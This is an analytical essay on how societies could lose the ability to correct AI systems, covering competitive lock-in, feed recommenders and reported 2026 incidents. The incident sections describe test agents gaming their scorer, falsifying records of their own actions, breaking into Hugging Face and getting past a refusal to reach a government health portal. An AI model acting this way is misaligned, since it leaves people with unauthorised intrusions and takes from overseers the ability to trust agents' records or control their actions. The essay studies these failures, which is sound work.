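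This objection seems correct but incomplete. People who depend on a system can still control it if they can change what it does or replace it piece by piece. Suppose a country's schools could no longer manage without software that marks essays, and the software had begun to reward long words. Instead of switching it off, the country could have engineers retrain it to reward clear argument.

But only people who can mark essays well themselves could judge whether the retrained version was better. If the country had stopped training them, it could only compare one program's marks with another's. Losing these skills therefore does more damage than the disruption from a shutdown would suggest, because people need the same skills to repair a system as to live without it. Electricity is different, since a household can tell whether its lights work without knowing how to run a power station.

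Maintaining those skills is itself a fallback, and it has drawbacks. A clinic that makes its doctors work unaided one day a week may find fewer adenomas on that day, and a law firm that trains juniors on work that software could do faster will have higher costs. Each would be protecting itself against a shutdown that may never come, while competing with others that don't take the same precaution.

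## How competition keeps a harmful system running

Competition may put a clinic at a disadvantage for keeping its doctors in practice, and it can also stop a firm from switching off a system it knows is harmful. This is competitive lock-in, in which each firm would lose too much by stopping alone.

### A game with two news sites

Suppose two news sites use software that writes headlines to win clicks. The headlines mislead readers, who slowly lose trust in both sites and cancel their subscriptions. If both sites keep running the software, each earns £2 million a year. If both stop, readers come back and each earns £3 million. If only one stops, its rival takes the audience and earns £4 million, while the site that stopped earns nothing.

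| | Rival runs the software | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Site runs the software** | 2 for the site, 2 for the rival | 4 for the site, 0 for the rival |
| **Site stops** | 0 for the site, 4 for the rival | 3 for the site, 3 for the rival |

If an editor expects her rival to run the software, she does better by running it too, because her site earns 2 instead of 0. If she expects the rival to stop, she still does better by running it, because her site earns 4 instead of 3. Game theorists say that running the software *dominates*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival's editor reasons the same way, so both sites earn 2 when they could have earned 3, an outcome known as the prisoner's dilemma. Both editors may understand the harm, and either could switch her software off at any time.

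A fine of 2.5 for running the software reverses the result. If its rival runs the software, a site now earns −0.5 by running it too, which is worse than the 0 it would earn by not running it. If its rival doesn't run it, the site earns 1.5 by running it and 3 by not running it. Both sites therefore stop, neither pays the fine, and each earns a million more than it did before the law.

A smaller fine might not be enough. With a fine of 1.5, an editor whose rival has stopped will stop too (3 against 2.5), but an editor whose rival is still running the software will keep running it (0.5 against 0). Both could therefore keep running it simply because neither trusts the other to stop first.

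Firms can sometimes stop using the software without the threat of a fine, because they compete repeatedly. Suppose each site stays off the software as long as the other does, but returns to it for good if the other ever cheats. A site that cheats gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If the owners give each year half the weight of the year before, the later losses count as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. Cheating then gains nothing overall, and it makes the site worse off if the owners give later years more weight than that. If each year has 0.9 times the weight of the year before, the later losses add up to 9.

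This works only if each site can see what the other is doing. If a site can hide its cheating for two years, it collects the extra million twice, and the weight has to be at least 0.71. If it can hide for four years, the weight has to be at least 0.84. Both sites also have to expect to keep competing, because a site that could use one good year to bankrupt its rival would have no reason to fear retaliation. Repetition makes stopping possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each editor expects the other to run the software for ever, neither gains by stopping first.

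The table is also based on the assumption that both sites would be better off if both stopped. If the headlines hurt readers but neither site lost subscribers over them, the sites would be profiting from harm to other people. A law could still stop them, but a rival's promise to stop would not, and calling their situation a lock-in would understate their responsibility.

### What students would pay to escape

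The numbers for the news sites are invented, but economists have measured something similar among social media users. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. The researchers asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They would later draw an offer at random, and a student would get it only if her answers implied that she would accept. Students who exaggerated their price therefore risked missing a payment they would have accepted.

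Users wanted $55 on average to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual reasoning in economics, the apps therefore make them better off. The researchers then asked users about a deal in which they and all the other participating students at their university would deactivate together. TikTok users would *pay* $24 on average for that, and Instagram users $6. Sixty per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay something.

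These answers fit the payoff table surprisingly well. If a campus without TikTok counts as 0, the average user is at −24 when everybody uses the app, and leaving alone would lower her payoff by another 55, to −79. The researchers also asked users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate if the other participants had already received an offer of money to do so, and the average was still $39. So the average student prefers to keep the app whether or not the others are leaving, but would pay to have everybody leave.

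To check that students weren't just expressing dislike of technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps. On average, users wanted to keep those apps in both situations. People who wished the social media platforms away most often said they still used them for fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent gave this reason for TikTok and 76 per cent for Instagram.

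Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to get away from the platforms. Participants also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45 per cent chance of happening. Their doubt probably weakened the results, because those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

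When the researchers simply asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes but only 33 per cent of TikTok users did, although the TikTok users had offered more money. This result is harder to explain, but some TikTok users may have wanted a month off for the whole campus without wanting the app gone.

Here the users are trapped, and a company that can profit from this won't help them leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a firm can raise demand by making it more unpleasant *not* to own its product. Their example is Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone in a conversation can see who lacks an iPhone.

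### Why the fine may never arrive

Those who profit from a system may use their influence to stop a fine from becoming law, which Clarke calls regulatory capture. This may seem unlikely in the story of the two news sites, since both sites would gain from the fine.

The company that sells the two sites their headline software would oppose the fine. If each site pays it £1 million a year, an effective fine would cost it £2 million a year, and it could sensibly spend almost that much on lobbyists. Readers may lose £10 million between them, but if there are five million readers, each loses £2 and has little reason even to write a letter. The sites could fund their own campaign, but each would rather the other paid for it, so they face the same dilemma again. Futerman expects those who profit from AI systems to go further and lobby for laws that entrench society's dependence on them. Reformers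 would then have to repeal those laws before they could pass their own.

When the price of a share changes on one stock exchange, offers at the old price remain for an instant on the others. A fast trader can buy at the old price before the seller cancels the offer. Everybody has the same news, so the profit goes to whoever reacts a few millionths of a second sooner. Trading firms have spent heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges to win these races, and a firm that stopped spending would lose to its competitors.

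Ordinary market data don't show the races, because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015, including those for failed orders. Each of the 100 largest companies had on average 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22 per cent of trading in these shares.

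Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market without the races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to be able to trade at once, by 17 per cent. They put the sums at stake in share-trading races worldwide at $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race. These figures are rough because they apply London's rate to exchanges that work differently. The cost to any one investor is small, about £4.20 on every £100,000 traded, and electronic trading as a whole has made markets cheaper to use. The harm is modest, but it is still a good example of lock-in because hardly anyone defends the races as a way of finding out what a company is worth.

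An exchange could end these speed races by collecting orders over a brief interval and processing them together, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier would be worth almost nothing. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) explain why exchanges might not want to. In their model, competition keeps trading fees low, and exchanges make their extra profits by selling speed to traders. Like the company that sells software to both news sites, exchanges profit from the race between their customers, but they also write the rules of the market.

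One exchange, IEX, has broken with its competitors by slowing incoming orders. It passes them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second, while its software reprices or cancels offers whose prices are about to become outdated. The delay is at least 35 times as long as the usual winning margin in London. In September 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let IEX extend the method from shares to options. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, challenged the decision, but a federal appeals court ruled against it on May 29, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026).

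The regulator sided against a very powerful company, one that handles about 30 per cent of US trading in share options according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026). This is evidence against the claim that rich companies always capture their regulators. But InvestmentNews also puts IEX's share of the stock market at only about 3 per cent, so firms can go on competing on speed in the rest of the market. The case was also more than a dispute between the public and an industry. Citadel's lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026), and the SEC had acknowledged that the delay would directly benefit some trading firms over others. Reform may have been easier because some firms stood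 to profit from it.

### Language models that compete for an audience

The speed race wastes money without making anyone dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition could make language models less truthful. They had two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions, and another language model, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

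| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model won more often and misled people more often, even though its instructions told it to stay truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In the top left corner of the payoff table, two rivals both switch to the trained version of Qwen for their social media posts. Each would still win half the contests, but their readers would get nearly three times as many false posts.

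The effects are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Its 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred, and its election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's disinformation. Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so success doesn't require lying. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less honest but won almost no extra customers.

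The audience was also artificial. In a check with real people, participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch 56.2 per cent of the time (520 of 925 choices), which suggests that the gain in persuasion carries over, at least for sales. But they chose only once between two descriptions, whereas a customer who receives a case that isn't silicone can return it and write an angry review. A seller who expects that has less to gain from lying.

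### Whether AI developers can afford to pause

The companies that build the largest AI models face a choice like that of the editor who expects her rival to keep going, but with far more at stake. A company that pauses may lose the customers and investors who would have paid for its next model. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on which safeguards it needs before it develops more capable systems. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

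Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work within months. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and using its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

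These pauses count against the strongest version of lock-in, in which a company can't stop for even two weeks without ruin. They are weaker evidence that a company will make a real sacrifice for everyone else's safety. A model that breaks into other firms' computers also exposes its owner to lawsuits and lost customers, so running it was less attractive than in the payoff table. The summer pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run.

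In a September 12 essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

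The evaluators could reduce how long a company could secretly break an agreement, though they wouldn't slow anybody down by themselves. In the example of the news sites, faster detection made it easier to keep both sides to their agreement. But the companies still have nothing like the fine. The accord on internal controls and outside auditors that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

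### Vetoes that nobody can afford to use

Futerman sees the same problem in the world he imagines, where organisations are automated but people keep a veto over them. An organisation that uses its veto to shut down its AI systems may fall behind because people would do the work less well. It may also fall behind if its owners intervene only to make the AI serve them better, because the changed AI could be less competitive. Owners who realise this might never use their vetoes, which would then be merely formal. Or they might use them and lose the market to organisations that never use theirs.

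How quickly that happens depends on how much the veto slows growth. Suppose organisations that use vetoes start with half the economy and grow by 8 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the organisations without vetoes have 59 per cent of the economy, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law. If those organisations grow by 30 per cent a year instead, they have almost 98 per cent. Futerman doesn't estimate the difference in growth rates, and the argument is hard to assess without it.

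The owners could escape if they all used their vetoes together, but each would prefer that the others shut down first, so that it could beat them before using its own veto. Futerman suggests that this may be a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which case the threat of later retaliation can't enforce an agreement. AI systems would probably do much of the negotiating, and their willingness to take risks or strike bargains might be mostly fixed by their initial training. People who profit from the existing arrangement could also sabotage the talks.

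In a comment on his post, sfv calls the pathway where people could veto the system but would lose too much by doing so "a bit too probable". The commenter suggests working out how the result depends on the number of AI systems and on how much their goals differ.

### Whether coordination gets easier

Tom Davidson, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that there could be few enough competitors for them to reach an agreement. He expects a few countries and a few companies to lead in AI, with perhaps dozens of people in charge of them, and he doubts that these people would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power. They would probably deal with one another repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation could support an agreement. Governments can also regulate companies. If engineers have made AI systems truthful, each leader could have an AI adviser that warned her where the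 competition was heading and helped her negotiate a way out.

This argument is much stronger for the people at the top than for anyone else. Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose their influence while a small elite keeps its own. He also describes a less comfortable future, in which about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Truthful advice is available in that future, but many customers prefer AI systems that play down the dangers.

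Proponents of gradual disempowerment reply that smarter parties may not find collective problems any easier to solve. The payoff table partly supports them. If the sites faced this choice only once, even a brilliant and perfectly honest adviser would tell either site to run the software, because doing so gives it a higher payoff whether its rival runs the software (2 rather than 0) or not (4 rather than 3). Greater intelligence would help if the sites used it to change the game, for instance by finding an easy way to check what the other is doing or a contract that neither can break.

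In London share trading, six firms won 82 per cent of the races that Aquilina and colleagues counted. They kept racing even though they met hundreds of times a day and had excellent information. This seems hard to reconcile with Davidson's argument, but it isn't clear that the firms wanted to stop. They did about 80 per cent of the buying and selling at stale prices but supplied only about 42 per cent of the offers that went stale, so much of their profit came from slower traders. Agreeing to slow down might also have broken competition law.

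AI developers may have better reasons to agree, because a disaster could hurt all of them. Davidson's case is strongest if no developer can gain a decisive lead in one step, since each would still face retaliation from the others, and much weaker if a few months of extra progress could put one company permanently ahead. The case also depends on whether AI advisers can be trusted. Davidson grants that competition pushes companies to rely on AI systems even if those systems are not reliably on people's side, and a leader who asks such a system whether it is time to stop may not get an honest answer.

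## Systems that work against correction

An AI adviser that lied about whether it was time to stop would be a new kind of obstacle. In the cases so far, the resistance came from people. Police officers falsified their figures, Australian officials ignored warnings about Robodebt, and users campaigned to bring back GPT-4o. The software stopped once the people in charge decided to stop it. A system that worked against correction might keep running even after everyone had agreed to remove it, so many writers on AI treat such resistance as the mark of a genuine loss of control. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only cases in which AI systems undermine oversight, and Christiano considers AI systems that seek power the main way bad proxies could become permanent.

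A system that resists correction can also adapt to people's attempts to correct it. If a hospital's scheduling software acted to prevent its own removal, it would respond to the director's plans to replace it by creating new obstacles. Ordinary scheduling software doesn't become harder to replace because someone plans to do so.

### Two forms of opposition

Clarke writes that AI systems might oppose correction by shaping what people see and want, or by acting to prevent people from stopping or changing the systems.

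He expects systems to become able to change people's values as well as their view of the world, for example through addictive games or very persuasive media. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms already do something similar. A society changed in this way could have a working off switch but never want to use it.

This form of opposition doesn't require a plan. Clarke imagines an AI police service that has to minimize complaints by the end of each day. Advertisements to convince the public that complaining is useless would take too long to work, but the service might offer better protection to people who don't complain. Residents would learn to keep quiet, and the police chief would lose his best source of information, even though the software wasn't targeting him or the off switch. Ordinary proxy optimization can damage people's ability to notice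 a problem.

Preventing a shutdown requires more foresight. Suppose the police software scores one point a day for 100 days, but there is an even chance that the city will switch it off after day 10. Its expected score is 55 points. If it could prevent the switch-off by giving up 5 points, its expected score would be 95, so software that maximized its total score would prevent the switch-off. It would not need to value its own existence to do this. But if its score covered only the current day, preventing a switch-off next week would not raise that score.

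Clarke therefore thinks people's prospects are better if AI consists of many services with narrow, short tasks. More general systems could divide their opponents' attention, undermine leading opponents, or cut funding for research on AI that can pursue hard-to-measure goals. Vanessa Kosoy objects in a comment that the world is unlikely to stay with narrow services, because companies and governments can gain so much from systems that plan far ahead.

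Clarke cites the colonisation of New Zealand as a historical precedent. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British at first made them better off, and no tribe could safely refuse it, because wars devastated the tribes without guns. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once established, the British broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it and fought the Māori who resisted. Rohin Shah finds this close to how he would expect an AI failure to happen. The colonisation is a good example of how opposition can make an early mistake permanent. But the settlers were people who wanted land, so the precedent is not evidence that software trained on a proxy would start to resist anyone.

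Shah gives no argument for ranking dependence and opposition above Clarke's other three mechanisms of lock-in, but there is a fairly good one. Competition, regulatory capture and ambiguity keep people from agreeing to act, which a scandal or a new law can change, while dependence and opposition can persist after people have agreed. People can reduce dependence by building a substitute, as OpenAI did for most users of GPT-4o, but a system that opposed its own removal would have a reason to interfere with the substitute.

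By this standard, a system that merely scores well on a bad proxy is a much smaller threat. Robodebt's averaging rule did a lot of harm, but it couldn't respond to its critics. Until recently, the same would have been true of almost any real example of a harmful proxy. Two incidents in 2026 are harder to classify.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, language models that carry out long series of actions on a computer, could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by using a particular weakness. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models. Stuck agents began to leave one another messages, which OpenAI had not intended to be possible, and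 some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

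METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many agents already had correct answers, which they had found by a shortcut. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also check *how* they had found them. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, OpenAI also named attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver.

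METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications in detail.

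The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check their methods, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Breaking into another company's systems did not raise their score.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

- In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On July 4 the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.
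- On July 8 agents created a new message board.
- From July 11 to 13 agents attacked Hugging Face, which then shut them out and disclosed the attack on July 16.
- On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and the next day it connected them to the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums this up as a failure both to see the signs and to act on them. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI finally learned, partly by accident, that its agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

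OpenAI had removed the messages from the message board without changing the model's tendency to write them, and new copies of the model started writing them again within a day or two. This was probably not defiance. METR found that the agent that started the main board in July didn't even know about another board that agents had set up five hours earlier. Christiano had predicted that people would patch such systems with ad hoc restrictions like this one.

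### Whether the agents resisted people

The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries. These were small tests and easy to spot. In the cases METR saw, the agents always wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

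The agents also put up little resistance when Hugging Face shut them out. One wrote that it would wait, and another told the rest that its access no longer worked. Earlier, some agents had agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results might help others. An agent intent on its own survival would be unlikely to agree to that. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and OpenAI reports that a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

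This is some evidence against resistance to shutdown, but the tampering is still worrying because people supervise agents by reading the same records that the agents were learning to falsify. A false record that fools a scorer may also fool an engineer who reads it later, whatever the agent's aim was. On a very small scale, this resembles Clarke's first worry, that AI systems will interfere with what people can see.

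METR's conclusions depend on such records too. It had about 1,300 of them, most far too long for three people to read, so it delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were instances of that same model. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled its investigators, or that they missed subtler tampering.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident was much smaller, but it went unnoticed for longer. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names.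 The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Both descriptions seem fair. The agent got around a refusal of access, which is different from an attempt to stop or change the agent. Nobody was trying to do either, because nobody knew what it had done.

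OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that the government released on November 23 to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

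The portal therefore stayed open for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record what had happened and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the agency took five more to act. OpenAI said it had spent the second delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

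Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

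### Whether control held

On one reading, these incidents show that control held. Hugging Face ended the attack within days, OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the research model away, and Australia closed the portal within hours of confirming the weakness. No agent prevented these responses. The damage also seems far below $1.4 billion, the level at which Stix and colleagues would start to call it loss of control. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing possible incidents. At $500,000 a day, it would take more than seven years to spend $1.4 billion.

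On the other reading, part of control had already failed, even though the agents could still be stopped. Control includes noticing an outcome in time to change it, and OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had ended it. In Australia, the agency responsible for the portal noticed nothing and had to rely on the company whose agent had broken in. The agents had also acted outside their authority, and METR found that those attacking Hugging Face often wrote that they knew this.

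The second reading correctly identifies what failed, but it doesn't establish a loss of control in the strict sense, because the failure need not be permanent. OpenAI had software that could read agents' reasoning and raise an alarm, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve the software's ability to catch this kind of behaviour. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models this capable with tools, and it paused some training. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents, which would make it less reliant on their goodwill.

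The attack also ended quickly partly because of luck. Early on July 12, before Hugging Face had shut any of them out, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. The attack might otherwise have gone on longer, so its quick end isn't proof of good control.

Getting around a barrier and resisting a shutdown may also have more in common than the first reading suggests. In both incidents the agents treated a restriction as one more obstacle to finishing the task, and a shutdown would be an obstacle too. The July agents may have accepted their shutdown only because they had no way around it. We can't tell from their behaviour at the end whether they were willing to stop.

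### Whether a proxy was to blame

A test score is a proxy for ability, so the Hugging Face attack looks like proxy optimization. The evidence for this is good, at least regarding the agents' immediate aim. They wrote at length about how to satisfy the scorer, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Why the agents were so determined to pass is much less certain. A test normally measures a model without training it, so the tendency must have come from earlier training. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. The company says only that this "may have contributed" to the behaviour. It also suspects that agents learned to communicate from training in which they were allowed to work together, a cause that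 has little to do with a bad measure. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

It is only an inference that proxy optimization caused the Medicare breach. OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers to questions in an internal test. An agent trained to score well on such questions would have a reason to get around a refusal, but so might an agent that followed its instructions too single-mindedly. The emails released in November cover who knew what and when, and don't settle why the agent acted as it did.

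The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In the Hugging Face case, METR couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also ruled out the most direct test of why it behaved as it did.

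## Social media feeds judged by these tests

The software that ranks posts on Facebook or TikTok is far less capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But it has for more than a decade influenced what billions of people see, and people who claim humanity has already lost control to a machine cite it more than any other example.

### What the critics claim

Stuart Russell makes the boldest version of the claim in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book about AI. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes his concession that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", though they directly influence billions of people. Russell says they typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He argues that an algorithm scores better by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by just finding items they like. In his account,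 people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for less harmful technology, describe social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, and say that humanity lost. In *The death of consensus reality*, Belshaw quotes Raskin calling a feed a "curation AI", which chooses the posts, videos and audio that people see and hear. In an interview transcript from The Singju Post, Harris calls it "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". They don't accuse the engineers of planning this. Maximizing engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time, seemed harmless, and people at YouTube didn't know that better recommendations would lead users into "rabbit holes" of ever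 more similar videos.

These claims combine the idea that feeds change what people believe and want with the idea that people can no longer do anything about it. The two ideas need separate evidence.

### How a feed could change its users

When someone opens an app with a ranked feed, software predicts how likely she is to click on, comment on, share or keep watching each post it could show her. It combines these predictions into a weighted total for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. Then it records what she does and uses that to improve its predictions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe a weakness in this method. People can click mindlessly, so predicting their clicks may not reveal the preferences that the software's designers hope to identify.

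Whether such software would gain by changing people depends on how far ahead it optimizes. Suppose a user clicks on 10 per cent of varied posts and 8 per cent of furious political ones, but after seeing 20 furious posts she acquires a taste for them and clicks on 15 per cent. Software that maximizes only the chance of the next click will always show her varied posts, and will get an average of 10 clicks over 100 posts. Software that maximizes total clicks over all 100 will show her only furious posts, because it will get an average of 1.6 clicks from the first 20 and 12 from the other 80, for a total of 13.6.

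A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change what people want to make them more predictable, but doubts that this happens now. Making people more predictable is hard, and an algorithm probably gains much more by finding what they already like. It might introduce someone to a YouTube channel she then watches every week, but that gives her new information without changing what she wants. The discussion also mentions a reason for more concern. Facebook has experimented with using deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, and this method can train software to plan several steps ahead. Facebook's paper doesn't make clear whether a method that looked only one step ahead would have worked as well.

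Russell later helped to study this question with colleagues at Berkeley. According to CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, they found that some recommender systems would manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and moods. The study used simulated users, so it shows that an incentive to manipulate people can exist, but not that any company's feed has done so.

Feed software could also change people without planning ahead. If the user in the example clicked on 11 per cent of furious posts from the start, even the one-step software would show them to her, she would come to like them, and it would keep showing them. A company can also plan ahead itself, by testing two versions of a feed for several months and keeping the one people use more. Russell's conclusion could therefore be right even if he overestimates how far ahead the software plans. But if the company's tests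 led to the change, the people who ran them share the blame, and a court can question them.

### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook tried to replace a bad proxy with a better one in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer videos and articles from businesses and publishers. He said that talking with people one cares about was good for wellbeing, while passive watching might not be, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

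In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. The documents suggested a second motive. People had been posting and commenting less during 2017, and some staff feared they would eventually stop using Facebook.

According to the same documents, a like earned a post 1 point, a reaction such as an angry face earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. The photo scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The same user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a furious post about immigration, a 5 per cent chance of giving it an angry face and a 4 per cent chance of commenting on it, so that post scores 0.05 + 0.25 + 1.2 = 1.5 and appears first. If every action had counted for 1 point, the photo would have scored 0.31 and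 the immigration post 0.14, so the photo would have appeared first.

Facebook's researchers saw something like this happen, writing that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they now posted more attacks because attacks spread further. Staff of one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. The researchers also had their own data, so the evidence does not come only from parties that may find it convenient to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning.

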